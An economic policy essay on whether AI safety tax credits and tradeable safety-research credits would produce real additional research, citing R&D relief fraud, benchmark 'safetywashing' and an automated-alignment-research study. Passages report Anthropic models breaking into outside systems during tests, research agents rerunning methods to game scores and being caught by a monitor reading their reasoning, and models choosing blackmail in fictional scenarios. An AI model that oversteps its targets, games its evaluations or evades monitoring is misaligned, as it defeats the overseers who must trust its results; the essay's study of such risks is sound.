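A company can also claim more without spending more by reporting other costs as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happened under a Chinese programme called InnoCom. From 2008, a company that qualified paid 15 percent tax on its profits instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, it had to spend at least 6 percent of its sales on research if it was small, 4 percent if it was medium-sized and 3 percent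 if it was large.

Economists call a threshold like this a *notch*, because crossing it changes the company's whole tax bill. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million might spend 7.5 million on research, or 2.5 percent of its sales. If it reports another 1.5 million, it reaches 3 percent and saves 3 million in tax. It could do this by hiring more engineers, or by reporting 1.5 million of managers' salaries and travel costs as research.

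The study used tax records from 2008 to 2011 covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies had little use for the programme before 2008 because their taxes were already low, and they began to cluster at 3 percent only after they lost that advantage. By 2011, reported research spending in the affected range was up by an estimated 25 percent among large companies, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones.

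Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, so the team could look for relabeling in companies' other administrative costs. Those costs dropped sharply at the threshold, which should not have happened if companies were only doing more research. For large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report.

This comparison can't show exactly how much spending was relabeled, because companies that choose to qualify may differ from those that don't. The team therefore built a model of companies deciding whether to invest, relabel or stay out, fitted it to the data, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabeled. Some of that may be innocent, since a company might really have cut its office costs to pay for research, or started to record research it had previously overlooked.

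The estimate also implies that about three-quarters of the reported research was real, and Chen and colleagues found that it made companies more productive. They also found an advantage to the notch. Companies had to apply for the programme and pass a special audit, so officials could concentrate on a limited number of them. In the team's simulations, when relabeling is common, a notch with this kind of screening can produce real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit open to every company.

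### British companies that did more research

The best evidence that research relief can work comes from Britain, where the government raised the size limit for its more generous relief for smaller companies. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) compared companies just below the new limit, which could claim this relief, with those just above it, which could not. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike, so a difference that appeared after the change was probably due to the relief. The team found no sign that companies had adjusted their assets in advance to get under the limit.

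Companies that qualified spent more on research and obtained more patents, even after adjusting for patent quality. The effects lasted up to seven years. The increase in patents is a good answer to the worry, described in the American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023), that companies might only relabel existing projects or add poor ones, since reclassifying an office manager as a researcher won't produce a patent. Other companies working on similar technology also became more innovative.

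*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that a 1 percent fall in the cost of research led these companies to do about 2.6 percent more research. It also calculated that British business research would have been around 10 percent lower from 2006 to 2011 without tax relief.

The response to the tax relief was strongest among companies that had trouble raising money. For them, the relief could pay for projects they wanted to do but couldn't afford. A large AI developer with billions of dollars from investors is in a different position, so it would be a mistake to expect it to respond the same way to a safety credit.

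### Error and fraud in the British relief

The same relief later became notorious for bad claims. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud had cost £338 million in 2020-21. It raised the estimate to £1.13 billion after examining a random sample of claims, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimated share lost in the scheme for smaller companies rose from 5.5 percent to 24.4 percent. As with the factory audits in Gujarat, officials found the extent of the problem only when they rechecked a random sample.

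Here are HMRC's estimates for all research relief in later years, as reported by Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026):

| Tax year | Share lost to error and fraud | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022-23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023-24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2025-26 (projected) | 5.3% | About £420 million |

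The last amount is 5.3 percent of the year's spending on research relief, which HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts at £8.0 billion. Even after the improvement, losses in research relief were large enough to be part of the reason the government's chief auditor qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts for 2024-25 (National Audit Office, *HMRC Accounts 2024-25*).

HMRC attributes the fall to stricter enforcement and new rules, including requirements that companies notify it before they claim and give more information about their projects. ABGI UK, which advises companies on such claims, suggests that the easy gains may be over, because the remaining disputes are more often about technical judgments. Nobody has good figures for the early years because HMRC only began to check claims systematically with those for 2020-21, as Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up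 to £10bn* (2024) points out.

These losses are consistent with the British study, which covered an earlier period and measured patents as well as spending. A generous relief can lead some companies to do more research and others to submit false claims. HMRC's figures also don't measure additionality, because HMRC doesn't count a truthful claim as an error even if the project would have gone ahead without the relief.

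### A 25 percent credit for AI safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a two-page memo, proposes that AI developers get a tax credit worth 25 percent of their qualifying spending. Eight areas of research would qualify:

- alignment, meaning work to make AI systems act in line with human values
- robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- security against attacks and unauthorised access
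- transparency, including ways to explain how a system reaches its outputs
- governance and risk management
- bias and fairness
- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI systems

The developer would have to publish its findings, except any too sensitive to release, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles the risks of its systems. Its qualifying spending would also have to exceed the previous year's. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

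The group took the plan to Republicans in Congress, hoping to get it into that year's budget bill. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) noted that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation and might find a financial incentive easier to accept. The plan doesn't appear to have become law. The Congressional Research Service listed four federal research credits in February 2026, and none was for AI safety.

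### What a $1 million increase would earn

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25 percent credit on that spending reduces Matrix's tax by $10 million.

The example doesn't give the previous year's spending, so suppose it was $39 million. Matrix meets the condition because its spending rose by $1 million. But the calculation applies the 25 percent to all $40 million, not only the increase, so the government would pay $10 million for a $1 million rise. An incremental credit at the same rate would pay $250,000.

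Haykel also calls the $10 million "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which is a different and much smaller benefit. A $10 million credit takes $10 million off the tax bill. If $10 million of income is exempt, Matrix saves only the tax on that income, which is $2.1 million at the American corporate rate of 21 percent. Here are the three versions side by side:

| How the benefit works | Matrix saves | Saving per dollar of increase |
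|---|---|---|
| Credit on all qualifying spending | $10 million | $10.00 |
| Tax exemption for $10 million of income | $2.1 million | $2.10 |
| Credit on the increase only | $250,000 | $0.25 |

The memo calls the proposal a tax credit, so the group probably intends the top row. Haykel says the spending condition ensures that the credit encourages new research instead of subsidising existing research. On this reading the credit does both, and in the example $39 million of the $40 million repeats the previous year's spending. If Matrix had always planned to spend $40 million, the credit would pay for no new research.

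The condition also creates a notch like the one in China. If Matrix spends exactly $39 million again, it gets nothing, but if it spends one dollar more, it gets about $9.75 million. A developer that expected to fall $500,000 short would have a strong incentive to do another $500,000 of safety research, or to relabel $500,000 of other costs as safety research.

The eight areas would make relabeling fairly easy, since most large developers already pay people to work on privacy, security and how users interact with their products. Matrix might move part of its privacy team into the safety budget and qualify without hiring anyone. The Treasury could prevent some of this by making companies recalculate the previous year's spending under the same definitions. The publication rule would also help, because outsiders could see whether the money had produced any research, though even good research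 might come from a team Matrix had always employed.

InnoCom's notch worked as well as it did partly because its audits were strict. Only a few developers would claim a large safety credit, so the IRS could examine each of them closely under any formula. InnoCom's experience is therefore a much weaker argument for a notch in a safety credit.

### Why last year's spending is a weak baseline

In a stable industry, a company that spends more on research than it did last year has probably made a decision to do so. In a fast-growing one, nearly all its costs go up every year. Suppose a developer doubles its total research spending each year while letting the share that goes to safety fall:

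| | Total research | Share for safety | Safety research | Credit on all of it | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1 billion | 4% | $40 million | | |
| Year 2 | $2 billion | 3% | $60 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Year 3 | $4 billion | 2.25% | $90 million | $22.5 million | $7.5 million |

The developer has cut its safety share almost in half, but it qualifies in both years and collects $37.5 million. Even an incremental credit would pay it $12.5 million, because the baseline is set as if safety spending would have stayed flat without the credit. Baselines for early Amazon projects were similarly set as if deforestation would continue at its old rate. A flat baseline ignores growth, so almost any expanding developer will look as if it has responded to the credit.

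Making the credit incremental would save money but weaken the incentive, because extra spending in one year raises the next year's base by the same amount, which American companies complained about in the 1980s. An extra dollar of safety research would earn a developer 25 cents this year but cost it 25 cents next year, for a gain of about 2 cents at an interest rate of 10 percent. The developer could earn more by bunching its spending. Spending $40 million every year would earn nothing, while alternating between $30 million and $50 million would earn $5 million every second year for the same total amount of research.

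Congress could base the credit on the share of research spending that goes to safety. With a base of 4 percent, the developer in the table would have needed to spend more than $80 million on safety in year 2 to earn a credit. But a single share for every company would reward those already above it, as California's regional averages did. A former U.S. research credit set its base as a percentage of sales, and the Congressional Research Service notes that research varied from 1.2 to 16.9 percent of sales across industries. If each developer's base were its own past share, those that had neglected safety would have the lowest base to exceed.

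All of these formulas are substitutes for an estimate of what developers would spend on safety anyway.

### Can a tax office recognise safety research?

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a similar credit. Under their proposal, the government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. This would give developers a reason to care about results as well as spending. But a serious failure might come years after the research, and a developer could do excellent research and still have an accident.

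The proposed AI safety credit is modeled on the American tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract much commercial interest. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that drug companies already had plenty of money. The credit changed which projects they chose, and they later won approval for hundreds of orphan drugs. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that rich AI developers don't need help. A research director with a large budget still has to decide which team gets the next cluster of chips, and a 25 percent discount might affect that choice.

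The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking claims. A drug regulator decides whether a treatment is for a rare disease and whether it works. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar, notes in his review of an earlier draft of the article that AI safety has no equivalent test. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad types of spending that officials can verify, such as tests of whether a system withstands attacks, and refine the list later. They accept that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge such claims.

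The line between safety research and ordinary product development is also unclear. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to safety subsidies, and notes that AI systems often score better on safety tests simply because they have become more capable. He replies that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy.

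That reply deals with only one kind of abuse. A developer can also benefit from relabeling without diverting any money. It can continue work that makes its product more reliable, which customers want anyway, and claim a quarter of the cost. The Chinese companies could likewise relabel expenses just by moving them from one accounting category to another.

### Selling the credit to someone else

A tax credit doesn't immediately help a developer that makes a loss and owes no tax. In a footnote, Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for such companies. The government would pay a refundable credit to the developer in cash. With a tradeable credit, a loss-making developer might sell a $10 million credit to a profitable bank for $9 million, and the bank would pay $10 million less in tax.

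This would create a market in certificates that companies earn by doing safety research, but the certificates would not be AI safety credits in the sense used here, because the bank gets a lower tax bill and has no research obligation to meet. If the developer would have done the research anyway, taxpayers lose $10 million, but nobody does less safety research because of the sale.

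## How much safety research would AI developers do anyway?

To judge whether credited safety research is additional, a regulator would need a baseline for each seller. The obvious starting point is what AI developers already spend on safety, but very little information about that spending is public.

### What outsiders can see

No large developer appears to publish audited figures for its safety spending. Haykel writes that developers spend substantially more on making AI systems capable and attractive to customers than on security and responsible development, but gives no amounts. The claim is very likely true, but a regulator can't calculate a baseline from it. Outsiders can count the papers a developer publishes and read the test results it releases with new models, but these don't show what the work cost, and they leave out research the developer keeps private.

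Letting auditors inspect developers' accounts would solve only part of the problem, because the auditors would still have to decide which work counted as safety research.

Few organisations are ready to do such audits anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation, concludes that there is no healthy market in independent verification yet. It proposes that government examiners inspect developers first, with accredited private firms helping later. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. The government would learn much more from these inspections and reports about whether developers follow safety standards. But a developer can meet a standard with a large or small safety budget, and an inspection can't show what the developer would have spent without credits.

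### Safety work that also improves the product

Customers want a chatbot that gets its facts right, so developers have a commercial reason to make their models more truthful. If that work pays for itself, a safety credit for it funds no extra research, just as a carbon credit cuts no extra emissions when it goes to a wind farm that is profitable from electricity sales alone.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how much safety and general ability overlap. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the benchmarks so that the score captured as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured about 71 percent. For each safety benchmark they then calculated

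capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between capability score and safety score

At 100 percent, the two scores put the models in exactly the same order. At zero they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The results varied enormously:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
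| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that people have disguised | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the top three safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from tests of general ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when gains in capability are presented as progress on safety. This can be unintentional, and they point out that people often treat research as safety research simply because a safety team released it.

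If a scheme issued a credit for every point that a developer's models gained on TruthfulQA, the developer could earn credits without hiring any safety researchers, by training a larger model that it was going to sell anyway.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model is right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent for chat models. Another measure, which only compares confidence with results, had a correlation of 20.1 percent. An AI developer that could choose its own measure would have much the same freedom as a forest developer choosing a reference area.

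These correlations are a warning about benchmarks, but they can't show whether a particular research project is additional. A researcher might make a model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods on the same model can control for this, though they add that later work has often dropped such controls. A low correlation doesn't prove additionality either. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't come automatically with a bigger model, but a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers may well insist on it, which would give developers a commercial reason to work on it without credits.

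### Later tests on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

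One of its examples is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ turned out to correlate more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a model.

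Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. On one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. The headline score depends on how many unsafe records the model catches and how many of its "unsafe" labels are correct. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores

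2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69

A program that doesn't read the records scores higher on R-Judge than five of the 21 real models, all of which could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer paid for its R-Judge score could therefore earn credits with such a program.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable agents completed ordinary tasks better (a correlation of 0.60), but capability had no consistent relationship with safety. More capable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour). This correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team added newer models, and the samples were small throughout. Models from different developers also differed in safety despite similar capability scores, which is a reason not to dismiss all safety work as a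 by-product of better models. However, the study can't show what the developers did differently.

A regulator might not avoid these problems by combining many benchmarks into one safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation. Whoever set the weights in a combined score would therefore decide which kind of safety research earned the most credits.

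### Work that the law already requires

If the law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the developer can't claim that it did so because of credits. Several laws now require work that would otherwise be an obvious candidate for a safety credit:

| Law | Main duties that resemble creditable work | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing the most capable general-purpose models, including with simulated attacks; assessing and reducing systemic risks; protecting the models from cyberattacks | August 2025 |
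| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing and following a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks; reporting the results of risk assessments | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A similar framework, which must also cover the security of unreleased models and risks from a developer's internal use of its models; annual independent audits | January 2028 |

New York's framework rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rules are identical to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. A developer that first qualifies as large after the start date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

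Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the state laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A developer that tests its model to comply with Illinois law has also tested the model it offers in Texas, so it could hardly sell the Texas tests as additional.

The laws still leave a lot of safety research voluntary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Research on social bias would rarely fall under that definition. The state laws also don't set a minimum amount of research.

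The laws let each developer write its own framework and then require it to follow that framework. Suppose two developers each have three outside groups test every new model, but one promises three groups in its framework and the other promises only one. The first earns no credits because it is legally required to hire all three, while the second can claim two of its groups as additional. Credits would give every developer a reason to promise as little as possible.

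Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to set minimum standards for these frameworks, which would limit this problem. Under its plan, if a developer showed that stronger safety measures were feasible, that could prompt the regulator to require them of everyone. This is a sensible way to raise standards, but it would conflict with a credit scheme, because a developer that published a better test might soon be legally required to run it and would then lose the credits it had been earning for doing so. Governments faced a similar conflict under the CDM, because their factories would have lost credits if venting HFC-23 had been banned.

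### A pledge that lapsed and a response to accidents

A regulator could also set the baseline from what developers promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on severe risks from very advanced AI. Less than a year later, as Haykel recounts, the company disbanded the team and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it gave the team.

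The pledge would have been a poor baseline even if OpenAI had kept it. If the company's total computing power grew tenfold after 2023, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of the total, and a baseline that treated the pledge as a permanent 20 percent would be ten times too high.

Research that deserves credits won't earn them if the baseline is too high. But a baseline set after the team closed could have been too low, and OpenAI might then have earned credits for restarting work it had already promised to do. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat the broken promise when estimating what OpenAI would have done without credits. OpenAI may never have intended to spend so much, or it may have intended to and then found a more profitable use for the chips. If each public pledge raised a developer's baseline, developers would soon stop making them.

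Accidents can also lead developers to spend more on safety. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. The company later moved staff to security, reliability and privacy. It also changed how it tests models before release, because its earlier checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. According to Anthropic, the new tests include a hacking exercise that can't be solved using only the permitted targets, to see whether the model will go beyond them.

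Anthropic did this extra work without needing a credit, but a scheme that used the previous year's staffing as the baseline would have treated it as additional. Suppose one developer has always had 150 people on safety, while another has 100, suffers a serious accident and raises the number to 150. The second developer earns credits for 50 people and the first earns none. The second would be receiving credits for responding to its own accident, much as forest projects in Brazil received credits for a fall in deforestation that the government had probably caused.

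A regulator could try to remove the effect by comparing the developer with its competitors, but an accident at one company may frighten the others into spending more too. The comparison would then be useless just when spending is changing most. Some of the staff also moved to reliability and privacy, which customers pay for, so it isn't clear how much of the extra work was safety research.

### Automated researchers at $4 an hour

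These baselines all assume that a given amount of safety research costs roughly the same from year to year. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents did one kind of safety research for a small fraction of what people cost.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten common faults in smaller AI models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the smaller model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

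For each benchmark, the team measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 70 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score. The team combined the results from the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. It rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and it kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

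The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The team had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults, and on those seven the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

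The comparison with people favors the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 percent on average, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. Anthropic also sells the model that powers the agents. The team treats the results as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, which is a fair reading.

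An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the chips for training, which a developer with billions of dollars can pay for without a credit.

In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent was trying to raise the same score the team used to judge it, and that score covered only the ten faults.

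The winning method needed about 2,400 training examples. One published training process used 125 times as many, and another used nearly 600 times as many. In its summary, Anthropic describes the method as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own process, but outsiders can't check that comparison. If Anthropic were selling credits for the improvement, its choice of comparison could greatly change the number of credits.

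### What cheap research does to a credit

The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. A regulator that issued one credit per paper would have had to issue 1,601 credits for a single study. Other units have their own problems:

| What earns a credit | How a seller could earn more without doing more useful work |
|---|---|
| A paper | Have agents write up every small variation |
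| An hour of research | Leave agents running, at $4 an hour |
| An hour of computing | Repeat experiments or make them larger than necessary |
| A gain on a benchmark | Resubmit the same model until it gets a lucky score |

The agents sometimes reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, even with no credits to earn. The team's monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of this kind. The team excluded these attempts from its results. But the monitor was another copy of Claude reading the agents' reasoning, and the team warns that future agents might try harder to avoid detection.

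Falling costs also make past spending a misleading baseline. Suppose a developer spent $10 million on safety research last year and completed 100 studies. This year it uses AI agents, spends $8 million and completes 2,000. It would earn no credits if they were awarded for spending above last year's level, but 1,900 if they were awarded for each additional study. Yet it would probably have switched to agents anyway to save money.

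A regulator could respond by raising the baseline as research gets cheaper, or by requiring more work for each credit. Either would require knowing how quickly costs were falling for each kind of research, which developers would know long before the regulator did. A company that knew its costs were about to fall would have a strong incentive to sell as many credits as possible first.

Agents won't make all safety research cheap. They did well in the Anthropic study because people had already chosen and checked benchmarks for the ten faults. The team limits its conclusions to faults that researchers can already measure. Some of the hardest work is on faults that nobody can measure yet, or on supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably judge. Suppose a university laboratory spends two years on such a problem and produces one excellent paper. If each paper earns one credit, the laboratory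 receives a single credit, which Anthropic's agents could have earned in about 20 minutes.

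## Would AI safety credits fail in the same ways?

AI safety credits are still hypothetical, because no government appears to require developers to do a set amount of safety research. Gan points out that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't reserve any computing power for such research either.

The closest proposal, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would make developers use a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25 percent, for safety research or donate it to nonprofits that do such research. The plan doesn't let developers trade, but a regulator who wanted to lower the cost might be tempted to let developers who do more than their share sell the excess to those who do less.

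### Two developers and eight credits

Suppose developers A and B each spend 100 units on research, and a new rule requires each to spend at least 10 of those units on safety. Without the rule, A would have spent 30 and B 2, for a total of 32. A already complies, so if the two can't trade credits, B has to add 8 and the total rises to 40.

If the two developers can trade, A is 20 units above its obligation, so it sells 8 surplus credits to B, and B goes back to spending 2. The total is then 32, the same as with no rule. Both developers have complied, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that A did all 30 units of its research.

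This is the "hot air" problem from Joint Implementation. Like Russia with its spare emission rights, A can transfer 8 units of research and still meet its obligation, because it was going to exceed that obligation anyway. A's surplus is more admirable because it comes from A's own choices rather than an economic collapse, but B still does 8 units less research.

A might spend B's money on more safety research, but nothing obliges it to. It also has no reason to earn more credits through extra research, because it already has 12 that B doesn't need. If several developers had surpluses, competition would push the price towards zero, as it did when Russia and Ukraine flooded the market. A might also refuse to sell, so that B has to spend 8 units on safety instead of on a stronger product. That is quite possible with so few large developers, but then the rule works only because no credits are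 traded.

The damage depends on the size of the obligation. If each developer owes q units, and max means the larger of two numbers, then

total without trading = max(30, q) + max(2, q)

total with trading = max(32, 2q)

| Obligation for each developer | Total without trading | Total with trading | Lost through trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 16 | 46 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
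| 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Trading does the most damage when each developer's obligation is 16 units, because the two obligations then add up to the 32 units the developers would have done anyway. When the obligation is 30 or more, A has no surplus, so any credit it sells represents research it would not otherwise have done. Trading then shifts the extra work to whichever developer can do it more cheaply, as economists intend.

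The regulator could also leave the obligation at 10 and give A credits only for research above a baseline:

| Baseline for A | Credits A earns without doing anything new | Total research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 25 | 5 | 35 |
| 28 | 2 | 38 |
| 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 35 | 0 | 40 |

Each unit that the baseline is set below 30 reduces research by one unit, up to the 8 that B needs. A baseline that is too high does less harm, but A then earns nothing for its first few extra units, even if it could do them more cheaply than B.

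As *AI Cap-and-Trade* points out, new companies could add to the surplus, because each one that beats the baseline receives credits. Suppose a small company spends 10 units on research, 9 of them on safety. It owes 1 unit, so it has 8 left to sell, which is all B needs even if A sells nothing.

### Sellers who need change nothing

Adverse selection is the carbon market failure most likely to recur with AI safety credits, because selling credits would be voluntary even if every developer had an obligation to meet. A university laboratory that already has a grant for its work could sell credits for less than one that would have to hire people. The evidence comes from wind farms, forests and farmland rather than AI, but the problem can arise wherever sellers know their own plans better than the regulator does.

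Wrong baselines are nearly as likely, although they would be too low rather than too high. A forest developer gains by forecasting too much deforestation, while a seller of safety credits gains if the regulator thinks the seller would have done very little safety research without them. The seller could delay some projects until after the baseline year, or change what it counts as safety research.

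An example based on Anthropic's figures shows how much the second option could matter. According to Aditya Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, which is a cautious choice when nobody is paying for safety. Suppose another developer also reports 6 percent, and a further 10 percent of its research computing advances both equally. If it starts counting that work as safety, it can report 16 percent the next year without changing how it uses its computing power. Chinese companies relabeled their office costs in much the same way.

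### Flaws made to be fixed

AI developers could game safety credits much as HFC-23 plants gamed carbon credits by producing extra waste gas, but regulators could prevent this fairly easily. If developers earned a credit for each flaw they fixed, a developer could skip a routine stage of safety training, let flaws appear, and earn credits for removing them before release. Customers would never see the flawed version, so the developer's reputation wouldn't suffer.

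If a credit instead certifies money or computing time spent on research, the developer gains nothing by making its model worse. There appears to be no evidence that AI developers have created flaws to get paid for fixing them. A safety credit would offer the profit margins that tempted the owners of the gas plants only if it were very badly priced.

### Self-reports and the auditors who check them

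Developers would know much more about their research than anyone else, and their record of reporting incidents is a reason for caution. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved RubyGems, a library of shared software. It has not said whether it reported the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks unclear rules may be part of the reason. A definition of safety research would probably be at least as unclear, and developers would have a financial stake in it.

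Honest reports can be unreliable too. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned that evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Cookstove projects had the same problem when they asked households how often they used their stoves.

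Outsiders may be able to check AI research better than they could check kitchens. Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. An evaluator with that access could rerun an experiment or look for failed attempts that the developer left out. So false or selective reporting is not inevitable, though it is likely if regulators rely on paperwork.

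Whether AI safety credits would fail in the same ways depends largely on who pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many assessors are small organisations that risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Some of their staff may come from those companies and still own shares in them, while others may hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

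The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat is much better evidence of auditors' leniency than a single collapse, which can't show how often it happens. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with AI assessors. But if sellers of safety credits could choose and pay their own auditors, the incentives would be the same, and it would be surprising if the results weren't similar.

### Findings that lapse

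A safety finding can lose its value when developers replace the model it describes, just as a forest credit loses its value if the forest burns. A test showing that this year's model refuses to help with cyberattacks is weak evidence that next year's model will refuse too. Some findings last longer. For example, the training methods that Anthropic's agents discovered in August 2026 also worked on somewhat larger models.

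Lapses are certain, but they should do less harm than fires because a carbon offset has to last for centuries, while an obligation to do safety research recurs every year. If B buys a credit for a test that is useful for one year, it needs another the next year, and the test may have protected people in the meantime.

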